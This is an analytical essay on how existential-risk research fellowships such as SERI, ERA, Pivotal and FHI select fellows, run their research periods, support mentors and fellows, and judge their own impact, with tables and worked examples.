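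SERI has published attendance figures and papers from its conferences, but these don't measure what students learned. An online audience of a thousand could include many people who watched one talk without paying full attention.

### From an interest to a proposal

In *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative asks applicants for a proposal of fewer than 500 words. It should contain a research question, a method, an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts about the project.

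SERI gives a study of the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, as an example of a project within its scope. It considers a study of how climate change affects health in California out of scope, and the question "What government policies would best reduce risks of pandemics?" too big for ten weeks. SERI also turns down projects that are merely relevant to a risk. Applicants have to explain who would use the findings and how the work would reach those people.

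This is a lot to ask of a second-year student, and it may favor applicants who can write confidently about reducing existential risk. Asking applicants for their doubts helps correct for this, since someone who has thought hard about a project usually knows where it might fail. SERI also offers office hours, which help students who don't have a professor to ask.

### How ERA chose 31 fellows in 2023

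ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* describes in unusual detail how a programme chooses its fellows. For its summer 2023 fellowship, ERA received 631 applications in 22 days from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. The two AI categories received 294 applications in total, compared with only 51 for nuclear war. Most applicants had heard about the fellowship through personal connections or the effective altruism community.

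The application form asked for a CV, which ERA gave little weight, and for written answers. Everyone answered the same questions on motivation, reasoning and experience, while other questions tested knowledge of one subject. ERA then interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each, asking every candidate in a subject the same standard questions.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
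|---|---|---|---|
| People who applied | 556 | – | 100% |
| Interviews | 80 | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Places | 31 | 38.8% | 5.6% |

ERA reports slightly lower rates, 13% for interviews and 5% for places, because it divided by applications instead of people. It had planned for about 20 fellows but liked so many of the candidates that it added remote places. Scores in different subjects weren't comparable, so the staff used their judgment to decide how many places each subject should get. An applicant in nuclear risk was therefore competing mainly with the 50 others in that subject.

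ERA sent its offers 16 days after the deadline. More than half the applications had arrived in the last three days, so the staff had to review over 300 applications and hold most of the interviews in little more than two weeks. ERA also gave feedback to about 20 people who asked for it.

### How an interview can change the order

ERA ranked the candidates in each subject roughly by a weighted average, with five parts for the application and three for the interview. It gave the application more weight because the form was much longer. Suppose two candidates, Amina and Ben, have these scores out of ten:

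| | Application | Interview | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 8 | 5 | (5 × 8 + 3 × 5) ÷ 8 = 6.9 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | (5 × 7 + 3 × 8) ÷ 8 = 7.4 |

Amina starts ahead but falls behind after the interviews. With these weights, a candidate who trails another by one point on the form has to score at least 1.7 points higher in the interview to overtake them.

The interview can count for more than its official weight. ERA interviewed only people who had scored well on the application form, so their form scores may have been close together. If those scores ran from 7 to 8 and the interview scores from 3 to 9, the form could change the average by about 0.6 points at most, while the interview could change it by more than 2. A programme that wants the form to count for more must first rescale the two sets of scores to have the same spread.

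ERA found some correlation between form and interview scores, but the interviews still changed the ranking of applicants considerably. It reasoned that if the two scores had matched very closely, it could have skipped the interviews. One reader replied that ERA should look into range restriction, which occurs when everyone studied has already passed a screen and makes a test look less predictive than it is.

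ERA interviewed only people who had scored perhaps 8 or 9 on the form, and a one-point difference on a long form may be due to a tired marker. If ERA had interviewed everybody, people who scored 9 would probably have done much better in the interview, on average, than people who scored 3, and the link between form and interview results would have been obvious.

The effect can be large. A correlation of 0 means no relationship between two sets of scores, and 1 means a perfect one. If the correlation among all applicants were 0.7 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be only about 0.4 among the top 13%. ERA's form could therefore have been a good test even if it matched the interviews poorly.

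Range restriction alone doesn't justify the reader's suggestion that ERA might do without interviews. ERA had to choose among 80 people with similar forms, so it needed some way to separate them. It matters more whether the interviews separated them well, and the change in order doesn't show that, because random scores would have changed it at least as much. To find out, ERA would have to compare the interview scores with the quality of the fellows' later research. Range restriction would be a problem there too, because all 31 fellows had passed both tests.

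A programme could get a better idea by also interviewing ten people chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject. This would take about five hours. The ten would need a real chance of a place, or the programme would be wasting their time.

### Mistakes, and the applicants' time

ERA listed its own mistakes, most of which would be cheap to fix:

- It didn't make clear how senior applicants should be. Some were too experienced, and several were under 18, which would have made them legally difficult to hire.
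- It marked one whole application at a time. A marker who loved the first answer may be too kind to the second, so ERA proposed having one person mark everyone's answer to the same question.
- Its form accepted answers over the word limit, and the staff then had to decide how much to penalize them.
- Its rejection emails contained so many links to other opportunities that some went to spam, and those applicants thought ERA had ignored them.

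ERA thought that marking one question at a time across all applications would mean waiting until after the deadline. A reader whose programme had received 750 applications said that markers with clear criteria could easily stop and start again as new applications arrived.

The most serious mistake was the length of ERA's application form. ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on it, but in a later survey 17 fellows reported spending 6.8 hours on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 20 hours. Nine of them thought the form was slightly too long, and eight thought it was about right.

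If all 556 applicants spent 6.8 hours each, the total was about 3,800 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If each of the 631 applications took that long, the total was about 4,300 hours. The interviews added only 40 hours, not counting preparation. On the lower estimate, applicants spent about 120 hours for each place ERA filled, and rejected applicants spent nearly all of those hours.

The real total could be far lower. Everyone in the survey had won a place, and people who spend longer on an application are probably more likely to succeed. If the rejected applicants had kept to two hours each, the total would be only about 1,300 hours. The fellows were also estimating from memory, and their estimates varied so much that a different 17 people could easily have averaged 4 or 10 hours. Anyone who applied in two subjects could presumably reuse some answers. But even 1,300 hours is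 a lot of applicants' time, and it doesn't appear in a programme's budget.

ERA pointed out that applying may itself be useful because it makes people think about existential risk. This benefit probably diminishes after the first two hours. ERA expected to shorten the form only slightly because it thought most of the questions were good, but it considered moving some of them to a second stage for the stronger candidates.

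Pivotal Research has gone further, cutting its application form after making a calculator to help people decide whether to apply, which showed that applying took a significant amount of their time. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) says that the main form should now take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they apply to. Only shortlisted candidates do a video interview, a mentor-specific work task and a personal interview. Like ERA's two hours, these times are the organizers' estimates, so Pivotal would do well to ask applicants how long they took.

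### The strongest applicants or the most helped

A programme that picks the strongest applicants may pick people who would have done well without it. ERA wondered if it could do more good by preferring people who had no other great options. It had decided not to ask applicants what they would do that summer if it rejected them, because asking would give them a reason to understate their alternatives and could put honest applicants at a disadvantage.

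Suppose ERA could score the value of each applicant's summer work. Clara would do work worth 10 at ERA, or 8 at another fellowship that has offered her a place. David would do work worth 7 at ERA, but only 2 in the summer job he would otherwise take. If ERA takes Clara, the total is 12. If it takes David, Clara goes to the other fellowship and the total is 15, so David seems the better choice.

But Clara would then take a place that the other fellowship could have given to someone else. Suppose its next choice is Elena, who would do work worth 7 there and 2 without it. The total is now 19 if ERA takes Clara and 17 if it takes David. A programme that rejects strong candidates because they have other offers may just cause another programme to reject someone else.

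Favouring applicants with few alternatives makes most sense when the others could find a good job or a doctorate without taking a scarce place from a similar candidate. Fellowships competing for the same people would do better to share information. In 2023, ERA forwarded a few candidates to CHERI, MATS and the University of Chicago's programme, though it thought there were probably better ways to coordinate.

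There are also practical reasons to choose the strongest applicants. Staff can judge a written answer much more easily than what an applicant would otherwise have done that summer. Mentors give their time more willingly to fellows who can use it, and fellows who struggle take up more of the research manager's time. However, a programme that always picks the most polished applicants will tend to pick people who have already had good mentors.

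ERA could take applicants' alternatives into account without asking about them. When it rejected people as over-qualified, it was in effect judging that they needed the fellowship less. It also considered offering remote status, with optional occasional use of the office, to fellows who already lived in Cambridge, so that people from elsewhere could have the in-person places. A founder could use facts like these to decide between candidates with nearly equal scores, and ask everyone about their other plans only after sending offers.

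### One university or the whole world

SERI draws its fellows from a much smaller pool than ERA or Pivotal. The latest figures come from different years.

| | SERI | ERA | Pivotal Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Continuing Stanford students | Anyone aged 18 or over | Anyone aged 18 or over |
| Places | 10 to 20 planned in 2020 | 30 to 35 (winter 2027) | About 25 (summer 2026) |
| Applications | 164 active (2026) | 631 from 556 people (2023) | About 830, if 3% got in |
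| Acceptance rate | 6% to 12%, if places are as in 2020 | 5.6% of people (2023) | Typically around 3% |

A Stanford student probably has a better chance at SERI than at Pivotal, but Pivotal's lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that its fellows are stronger. A programme can lower its acceptance rate just by advertising more. Pivotal encourages almost anyone who wants a career in AI safety to apply, and it pays $1,000 to people who recommend a successful candidate. Some of its roughly 830 applicants must have had very little chance.

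Accepting applicants from around the world also takes more staff time. If a first reading takes 15 minutes, SERI needs about 41 hours to read 164 applications, while Pivotal needs more than 200 hours to read 830. ERA now adds a second round of interviews and contacts candidates' references. It says it most values clear reasoning and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and it doesn't require formal research experience. Staff can't learn much about those qualities from a list of degrees, so they have to read the essays.

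A fellowship that accepts applications from anywhere may still draw most of its fellows from a few countries. In 2023, ten of ERA's 31 fellows were from the United States, nine were from Britain, and no other country had more than two. Most applicants also came from those two countries, so opening applications to everyone wasn't enough. ERA wanted a wider mix but was unsure how to get one. Many applicants had heard about the fellowship through people they knew, so ERA could start by advertising through universities and professors outside its usual circles.

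The timing of offers can favour insiders too. In its call for winter 2027, ERA (2026) said it would review applications as they came in and make offers as soon as it found suitable people. A friend of a former fellow may hear about the programme on the first day, well before a student in Nairobi who finds it two days before the deadline. The advantage may be small, because ERA scheduled its first interviews for after the deadline. ERA could remove the doubt by promising to make no offers before the deadline.

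It makes sense for a new programme with two staff to start at one university, as long as enough students there are interested. The programme can still open activities that need fewer resources to outsiders. SERI, for example, let people elsewhere watch its 2026 symposium online, but did not give them a stipend or mentor.

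## Running the research period

A programme has to decide which risks to cover before it recruits anyone, because each subject needs its own mentors and a staff member who can follow the work. In 2023 ERA had a research manager for each of six areas: AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change, and a miscellaneous category. A year later it accepted only AI projects.

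### ERA's move to AI alone

ERA explained the change in a footnote to its 2024 announcement, saying it wanted to direct its resources toward "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, the former manager for AI governance, replied that this description fitted AI just as well in 2023. ERA then gave two main reasons. One was the strength of Cambridge's AI researchers, which both von Knebel and the former climate manager doubted. The other, to which ERA gave more weight, was the success of its former AI fellows. ERA pointed out that four of the six people in its published alumni stories had gone on to work on AI safety.

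Six stories picked by ERA are weak evidence, and ERA warned when it published them that they were "not intended to provide proof" of its impact. Von Knebel recalled that there had been far more AI fellows, and that they had been much more senior on average, some with several years of work experience. The climate manager added that ERA had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and that perhaps three of those five had been free to take a job for more than three months. In one of the other subjects, 75% of the 2022 fellows already had jobs or doctoral offers related to AI risk, so people didn't need an AI fellowship to end up working on AI.

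The climate manager also suggested a better argument for the change: junior people can find work more easily in AI safety than in some other parts of the field. But some of ERA's AI fellows might have got those jobs anyway, or taken them from somebody almost as good. The fellowship might make more difference to a climate scientist who had never thought about existential risk. The manager thought the job market was, on balance, a reason for ERA's decision, but was not at all sure.

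ERA also lost some of the contact between fellows in different fields when it narrowed its range of subjects. In 2023 almost every event drew fellows from several areas, and the climate manager recalled many of them saying how useful this was.

ERA has since brought back biosecurity as a separate fellowship, which it runs with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a nonprofit. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. The summer 2026 round lasted ten weeks, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), and ERA scheduled it for the same dates as its AI fellowship. The biosecurity fellowship has its own three research managers.

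Pivotal's first biodefence fellowship, from August to October 2026, had a broader scope. Pivotal defines biodefence as the systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as early detection and protective equipment, and most of the fellowship's project areas don't have to involve AI. Pivotal said it started the programme partly because it expects AI progress to raise biological risks soon. It also thought the field was so short of people that a single group of fellows would matter a lot. Unusually for a research fellowship, it wanted some people who were better at running projects than at research, because much of the work needed in biodefence isn't research.

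SERI's 2026 call, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, still lists nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change as eligible topics. SERI can probably cover all four because Stanford already employs experts on each who can act as mentors. Its fellows also meet in small weekly seminars, so a student of nuclear policy regularly hears about the other risks. A founder without a large university nearby would do better to start with one or two subjects for which good mentors have already agreed to help.

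### Settling the project

Most first proposals are too big. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has a guide for applicants that pairs good proposals with bad ones, and the good ones are usually narrower. In one good example, the applicant would build "toy models" (very simplified mathematical models) of countries bargaining in a crisis, to look for ways to stop it escalating quickly. SERI considers that feasible in ten weeks. It advises against asking which government institutions would better represent future generations, because several papers already answer that question. It is also rarely interested in a quick overview of a problem that has its own experts. A proposal also needs a method, and "I will use my studies of economics" doesn't count as one.

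In a 2022 project in Cambridge, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney narrowed a broad subject to a manageable question. Companies make DNA to order, and someone could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. Pálya and Delaney asked only whether the existing guidance on screening such orders was technically feasible. According to CSER, they compared two techniques: checking an order against a list of known sequences, and using machine learning to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. They produced a policy briefing and began an academic review. Both were on ERA's staff by the following summer.

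Research managers at ERA begin this work before the fellows arrive. They ask who should be involved, what success would look like, when the project is due, where the fellow can get help, why the work matters and how to approach it. They also help the fellow write a theory of change, which is an account of how the research could reduce a risk. For the DNA project, the briefing might lead an official to rewrite the guidance, which might then lead a company to refuse a dangerous order. Managers found these accounts most useful when a project changed direction, because the fellow could see which assumption had failed and start again from there.

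In 2023, ERA's fellows had to submit an abstract, including their theory of change, by the end of the first week. They gave a midpoint presentation in the fifth of eight weeks, which left about three weeks for anyone who found then that their research question was wrong. In the last week, they gave a symposium talk and submitted a final piece of work.

### What mentors and research managers do

At ERA, the mentor helps adjust the project's scope, discusses the subject with the fellow and comments on the results. The research manager helps hire the fellow and find the mentor, then tracks progress, deals with obstacles and steps in if the fellow and mentor aren't communicating well. For example, if a fellow is testing whether an AI system will deceive its users, the mentor can tell whether the test measures deception, and the manager may notice that the fellow has spent three weeks on software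 that should have taken one.

Programmes differ in when they match fellows with mentors. According to *About the Fellowship*, ERA matches them after accepting the fellows, so applicants don't need to fit a particular mentor's interests, but they can't be sure whom they will get. Pivotal's applicants apply to individual mentors, and Häberli and colleagues say that a strong match with one mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background. Applicants to Pivotal therefore know early who their mentor would be, but someone with a good idea that interests none of the mentors may be unable to pursue it there.

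The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reviewed how fellows were matched with mentors in its 2020 summer fellowship, which ran entirely online. The organizers, Rose Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, found 18 volunteer mentors for 24 of the 27 fellows. They hadn't searched very hard, and they thought at least ten more of the people they had contacted would have helped if a fellow had been working on the right subject. This doesn't fit well with the common complaint that mentors are scarce, although FHI had an exceptional network.

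Eight of FHI's fellows said a mentor with more subject expertise could have supported them better. Seven of the eight still mostly gave their own mentor top marks when FHI asked if that person should mentor others. FHI concluded that expertise was helpful but not essential. In the two pairings that led directly to further paid work together, the organizers had expected the two people to get on. Two cases are very weak evidence, but there is no harm in considering personality when choosing a mentor.

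A research manager gives each fellow much more time than a mentor does. FHI's mentors spent about 170 hours in total, or roughly 7 hours per fellow over six weeks. ERA's managers in 2023 estimated their time per fellow as follows:

| Research manager's task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Discussing the theory of change and reading documents before the start | 2 to 5 hours in total |
| Weekly meeting, with preparation | 1.5 hours a week |
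| Comments on drafts, emails or code | Up to 0.5 hours a week |
| Talking about ideas and careers | Up to 1 hour a week |
| Chance conversations and online messages | Up to 1.5 hours a week |
| Comments on the final work | 1 to 2 hours in total |

Over eight weeks this comes to between 15 and 43 hours for each fellow. A manager with five fellows, about the average at ERA that year, would spend between 7.5 and 22.5 hours a week on them during the programme. Events and administration add to this, so a founder who plans to fit the job around a full-time research post will probably neglect one of the two.

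The weekly meeting follows a short agenda. In the second week, for example, an ERA manager would ask about urgent problems, help plan the midpoint presentation, discuss whether the fellow's goals had changed, leave time for anything else, and agree on specific tasks for the next week. The tasks help expose bad estimates. In ERA's example, a fellow plans to save time by using an existing implementation in a software library, but ERA explains in a footnote that no such implementation existed.

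Most of the fellows who answered ERA's survey liked their managers, and some valued casual conversations with them most. Others thought the managers were too junior. A few wanted joint meetings with their mentor and manager, and one felt their manager didn't care much about the project. Most fellows found their mentors much more useful on the research itself, so managers mattered more to fellows whose mentors were often unavailable. ERA warned that the unhappiest fellows may not have answered.

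FHI had no research managers in 2020, when two organizers looked after all 27 fellows. Four of the fellows wanted more structure or accountability from their mentors, which a research manager could have provided. ERA has since raised its requirements for managers. In an advertisement reposted in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Research Managers*, it asks for a strong background in the field. ERA now has more than 30 projects in each AI cohort. With seven managers, each would have four or five fellows.

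### From a question to a report: AI and nuclear weapons

Peter Rautenbach, a fellow in Cambridge in 2022, studied how machine learning might raise the risk of nuclear war. A nuclear power could use machine learning almost anywhere in its command system, and much of that system is secret, so he concentrated on early-warning systems and the software that helps people interpret a warning. He thought that nuclear powers were likely to adopt AI there, and that a mistake could directly affect a decision in a crisis. He also limited the study mainly to the United States and its allies.

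Rautenbach, mentored by Haydn Belfield of CSER, brought together existing research on nuclear accidents and on the flaws of AI systems. He ran no experiments but talked to at least six other people about the project.

In the resulting report, *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022), Rautenbach accepts that AI could help tired human analysts and reduce some errors, but he worries that operators will trust it too much. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the system and thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, so he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer who had seen a more accurate system be right for years might not have doubted it. Rautenbach recommends more research, nuclear policies that account for AI's flaws, and better training for operators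 in what the systems can't do.

He presented the work at the fellowship's symposium and, in September 2022, published an article on the same subject for readers interested in arms control, *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*. He had a further grant to finish the full report, which is dated November 9, about two months after the fellowship ended. Among other things, he suggested that donors pay for experimental wargames, in which people make decisions in a simulated crisis. He now uses such games in a part-time doctorate at the University of Leicester to study how AI affects people's decisions, according to European Leadership Network's *Peter Rautenbach*.

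A programme that counted only what fellows had finished by the last day would have left out the main report. The project also spanned two subjects. It could fit in an AI fellowship today, but one without nuclear specialists would be a worse place to do it.

### Workshops, talks and the final presentation

In 2023 ERA ran 34 talks, workshops and question sessions in eight weeks. The first two days were an introductory workshop on existential risk, with sessions on its history, its ethics and how to do a literature review. Fellows who were new to the field gained the most. Some said the workshop might have changed the direction of their project if they hadn't already chosen a question. ERA could have helped them by holding the workshop online a few weeks before the fellowship.

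Fellows rated what they had learned about the field at 8.4 out of 10 but their gain in research skills at only 7.1. ERA admitted that it had tried to teach research methods without much success. This is difficult because a fellow proving theorems about AI needs quite different training from one comparing treaties. It may be more practical for a manager to find each fellow one person who has used the relevant method than to run a workshop for everyone.

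The most common complaint about the events was late notice. One fellow rated them 9 out of 10 for quality and 2 for organization. ERA had also planned to introduce fellows to more people in the field in the later weeks, but by then the fellows wanted to get on with their research, and many potential contacts were on holiday in August. Visits to other organizations worked better than ERA's attempts at general networking events.

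Most programmes end with a presentation. SERI requires a poster and a talk. ERA asks for a symposium talk and a written output in whatever form suits the project, such as a policy brief, a technical report, or code with instructions. Few outsiders came to ERA's 2023 symposium, which ERA considered a missed opportunity. If a fellow's work is meant for officials or engineers, the manager should invite a few of them by name midway through the programme, while they are still likely to be free.

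### What FHI's remote fellows valued

FHI's fellowship lasted six weeks, from July 13 to August 24, 2020. Afterwards the fellows rated each part as harmful, neutral, valuable or very valuable, which FHI scored as −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table lists the highest and lowest averages and some in between.

| Part of the fellowship | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mentoring | 1.73 |
| Introductions to FHI's researchers | 1.67 |
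| Weekly conversation with another fellow | 1.44 |
| Conversations with the organizers | 1.38 |
| Social events | 1.32 |
| FHI's regular talks and seminars | 1.29 |
| Talks organized for the fellows | 1.08 |
| Final presentations | 1.00 |
| Small check-in groups | 0.81 |
| Five-minute talks in the second week | 0.76 |
| Default online office | 0.06 |

The four highest scores all went to one-on-one conversations. Hadshar set up about 80 introductions, which FHI guessed took its researchers around 100 hours. But fellows scored the 14 or so talks that FHI arranged specially for them lower than its ordinary seminars, to which it could invite them with almost no extra work.

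FHI thought the default online office did more harm than good because it got in the way of fellows who were trying to set up something livelier. The check-in groups' average score understates how well they did, because one group went badly and pulled it down from 0.96. At least two of the groups kept meeting after the fellowship.

FHI also asked the fellows how much of the value had come from each week. The averages were 15%, 17%, 16%, 15%, 14% and 16%, which add up to 93%, presumably because some people's answers didn't total 100%. FHI concluded that the benefit of an extra week didn't fall over the six weeks. That may be right, but it is hard to separate the value of week two from that of week five, and fellows who weren't sure could have put about a sixth for each. The answers also don't show how valuable a tenth week would have been.

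The review does show that a remote fellowship can work. The organizers had feared it would be awkward and unproductive, but the fellows rated their willingness to recommend it at 8.9 out of 10 on average. *Rapid Adaptation and Remote Delivery of Undergraduate Research Training* (2021), a study of another summer programme that moved online during the pandemic, also concluded that such programmes can meet their core aims virtually.

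The results of the online fellowship in summer 2020 can't show how much better or worse it would have been in person. Many students had lost their other plans that summer, so the fellowship didn't need to be very good to beat the alternative. Some parts may also have scored badly because they were online. The organizers thought the special talks might have been much more valuable with everyone in one room. The virtual office failed, but that isn't evidence that a physical office would fail too.

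FHI had one comparison, an earlier version of the fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in person with 11 fellows in 2019. FHI's organizers thought a larger share of those fellows had been clear successes by the end. The smaller group may have received more attention, or it may just have been lucky. ERA could offer a better test because it had both in-person and remote fellows in the summer of 2023, with the same staff, though the two groups might have differed from the start.

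### Fellows' mental health

Fifteen of FHI's 27 fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health during the programme, and the organizers judged three of these cases significant. It is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed, because it took place during a pandemic and FHI had no estimate of how the same people would have felt otherwise.

Four fellows said that the fellowship had contributed to their difficulties. Two blamed its open-ended commitments and the lack of a clear path to success, one blamed feeling like an impostor, and one had trouble with time zones. Only the last is mainly a problem of remote work. ERA's managers also saw impostor feelings among the fellows in their office in 2023, and responded by pointing to the work they had already done and the demanding selection they had passed.

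Thirteen of FHI's fellows said the programme had supported them in their difficulties, mostly through individual conversations with organizers. These conversations took a lot of time, but a programme that cut them to save money would lose one of its few ways of finding out that someone was unwell.

FHI told its fellows on arrival that several different outcomes could count as success, and later thought it should have told them sooner. A fellow who expects to publish a paper, and learns in the first week that a well-supported decision to leave research would also be a good result, has already spent a month worrying about the wrong thing. The organizers also warned against setting a single fixed target, because that would be hard on other fellows. A manager can instead agree on two or three acceptable outcomes with each fellow.

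Timing also matters. ERA held its 2023 self-care workshop in the sixth week of eight, after most of the pressure had built up. Fellows may also hesitate to tell a research manager that they are struggling if the same manager will later write them a reference or help decide on further funding. It is safer to give them someone else to talk to, such as the community health lead ERA has employed.

### Six weeks or twelve, a paper or a career

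FHI's six-week research period was among the shortest. ERA ran for eight weeks in 2023 and has since moved to ten, Pivotal's fellowships last nine, and SERI and XLab have settled on ten. The Chicago School of Existential Risk, XLab's predecessor, advertised twelve.

Fellows tend to want more time. In 2018, fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism said six weeks was too short. The organizers lengthened the programme to eight weeks in 2019, and fellows said that was too short as well. The organizers doubted that two more weeks would have added much. In 2020, five of FHI's fellows and two mentors wanted a longer programme. Fellows who enjoy a paid summer have little reason to want a shorter one, so their requests are weaker evidence than they seem. A longer programme shuts out people who can't leave a job or whose university holidays are short.

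The right length depends on what the fellowship is supposed to produce. FHI's organizers thought six weeks was slightly too short for a research project but long enough for fellows to make contacts, learn about the field and reconsider their careers, which they expected to matter more than the papers. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says research contributions are "not the main goal" of its *Summer Research Fellowship*, and most of the researchers it hired over four years had been fellows there. For an organization that needs staff, a summer of working together is a much better test of a candidate than an interview. By contrast, Pivotal said in 2025 that its fellowship "centres around producing high-quality research output", usually a paper.

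The two aims overlap. At FHI, two fellows and a third collaborator who met through the programme won a biosecurity competition with a joint paper, which gave them a publication, a prize and colleagues. Employers also want to see a piece of work, so a fellow who makes many friends but writes nothing may find it hard to get hired. Spending all ten weeks alone finishing a paper is risky too, because the fellow may never meet the person who would have hired them.

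A programme should be honest with fellows about which aim comes first. The Future of Humanity Institute's page for applicants, *Summer Research Fellowship*, gives the expected output as "a research article or similar", but the organizers expected most of the benefit to come from elsewhere. Fellows could reasonably have felt they were failing when they were doing what the organizers hoped for.

If the aim is mainly to help people choose a career, six to eight weeks is probably enough, and the programme can take more fellows for the same money. Ten to twelve weeks makes more sense if the programme expects finished research, particularly when fellows will collect data or need a week or two to settle in a new country. Even then, some good projects will run over.

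### Money to continue

Programmes increasingly deal with unfinished projects by paying some fellows to stay. Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding, mentoring and office space after its AI fellowship, and up to two months after its biodefence fellowship. It accepted about 90% of extensions in its last AI cohort, presumably 90% of those that fellows applied for. ERA offers its "top fellows" full-time funded positions as Research Scholars for at least six months.

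Extensions make the debate over program length less important, because strong projects can continue while weak ones stop on time. They can also support fellows until a job or doctorate begins. But they are expensive. Pivotal's basic stipend is £6,000 for nine weeks. At the same weekly rate, six more months would cost about £17,300 per fellow, so extending eight fellows would cost about as much as the stipends for 23 new ones. That can still be good value if those eight produce most of the useful research.

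A 90% acceptance rate for funded extensions doesn't separate strong projects from weak ones, unless managers have already discouraged the weaker fellows from applying. An extension could also let fellows put off a career decision for half a year. A programme can reduce this risk by asking for a short plan that describes the finished product and what the fellow will do afterwards. It should decide on extensions at least two or three weeks before the fellowship ends, since fellows may have to give up a flat or turn down another job.

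A programme that can't afford extensions can still introduce fellows to funders, as long as it starts early enough. One of FHI's 2020 fellows won two grants to continue, and Rautenbach's grant let him finish his report.

### Signs that a programme is failing

Organizers can spot the worst problems while there is still time to fix them.

- Projects are too large. By the end of the second week, a fellow should be able to describe the finished work in a few sentences. If several fellows reach the midpoint with pages of notes but no draft, result or working code, the managers approved questions that were too broad and should cut them immediately.
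- Mentors are absent. Most volunteers mean well but have other jobs, and a junior fellow may be too polite to complain. If a mentor misses two weekly meetings in a row, the manager should contact them and start looking for a replacement. It helps to keep a list of spare mentors from the beginning.
- Fellows have no next step. About two-thirds of the way through, each fellow should have a plan for the month after the programme, even if it is only to return to a degree and finish the paper. Fellows who are waiting to finish their research before they apply for anything may need a push.
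- Nobody complains. FHI's organizers admitted that they hadn't thought about how to draw out criticism, for example through anonymous forms or somebody outside the team. Staff who hear only praise in the third week should ask again in a way that makes it safe to answer.

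## Judging whether a programme was worth its cost

A fellowship can run smoothly and please its fellows but still achieve very little if most of them would have reached the same jobs without it. Funders therefore need to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened otherwise. ERA has at least written down how it expects to make a difference, which makes it easier to see where evidence is missing.

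### ERA's chain of assumptions

According to the theory of change ERA published for its 2023 fellowship, promising people would learn to do research, meet others in the field and find out whether the work suited them, and more of them would then make a career of it. ERA listed eight assumptions behind this theory and rated its confidence in each.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | ERA's main evidence |
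|---|---|---|
| The field needs such a fellowship, and good people will apply | High | More than 600 applications; conversations with funders and other organizers |
| ERA has the money, staff and space to run it | High | Past fundraising and two earlier rounds |
| Fellows want to learn | High | At least 81% put learning among their top priorities |
| Projects suit the fellows and represent the field fairly | Medium | ERA arranges mentors by personal fit |
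| Trying research helps fellows judge whether it suits them | Medium | The previous year's fellows valued this highly |
| Meeting people leads to collaboration | High | The previous year's fellows valued networking most; academic studies |
| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | ERA found speakers from several sectors |
| Fellows stay in existential-risk work | Low | "Some personal contact and rough googling" |

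ERA used "low" to indicate a lack of evidence more than doubt about the assumption. It guessed that about 80% of its former fellows were still doing relevant work, including organizing and building the field, and that about 60% were doing direct research. Most were still studying for degrees, so they didn't yet have much of a career to examine.

ERA was most confident about things it could observe directly, such as the number of applicants. It was least confident about the last assumption, which matters most to a funder. It also left out of the list the assumption that more and better research reduces existential risk. ERA acknowledged that people could dispute this but considered the debate too large for the post. Donors still need to consider it, because a fellowship that produces 20 good researchers does nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war if nobody with influence over nuclear weapons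 uses their work.

Some of the high ratings also look generous. Fellows who say they valued networking may never have worked with the people they met. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (De Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses a better test of the value of meetings. After Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting, the study compared papers that were due to be presented there with papers from other meetings. Presenting at the conference raised a paper's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. This is much more convincing than a survey because the cancellation didn't depend on the quality of the papers, although the study measured citations rather than collaboration.

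ERA cited a study that partly contradicted its own view that trying the work helps people judge their fit. The study, by Callanan and Benzing (2004), linked internships to finding a career-oriented job, but not to greater confidence that the job was a good fit.

ERA also saw a moderate risk that its programme would fail because fellows produced little research, made few contacts or were put off the field by the programme. It thought poor training and low satisfaction were less likely. But it admitted that it was hard to see who would count as a failure if success included both fellows who stayed in the field and those who tried research and sensibly left. ERA could have avoided this problem by predicting how many fellows would be in the field after two years and deciding in advance what result would make it change the programme.

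### Where former fellows work

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest set of alumni records, with 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, so the records include only people who mentioned their fellowship there, and he thinks these are at most half of all alumni. Around 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and then made his own judgments, but he says he had no formal definition of AI safety work and was "eyeballing it a bit". Some of the people were still on a fellowship, which would have raised the share if he counted them as working in AI safety.

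Comparing programmes by how many alumni went on to another fellowship requires less judgment, because a second fellowship is usually easy to recognize on a profile. Of the 84 ERA alumni, 17 (20.2%) had done another fellowship afterwards, compared with 15 of the 218 MATS alumni (6.9%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Clay suggests that ERA may come earlier in a career than one would expect from its competitive selection. Thirteen people had gone directly from ERA to the fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, or from GovAI to ERA.

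These overlaps make credit hard to assign. If someone attends ERA and then GovAI before joining a think tank, both programmes can count that person in their results. Clay's figures for the nine fellowships add up to 665, so he presumably counted some people more than once. A funder who added up the successes each programme reports could easily pay for the same researcher twice.

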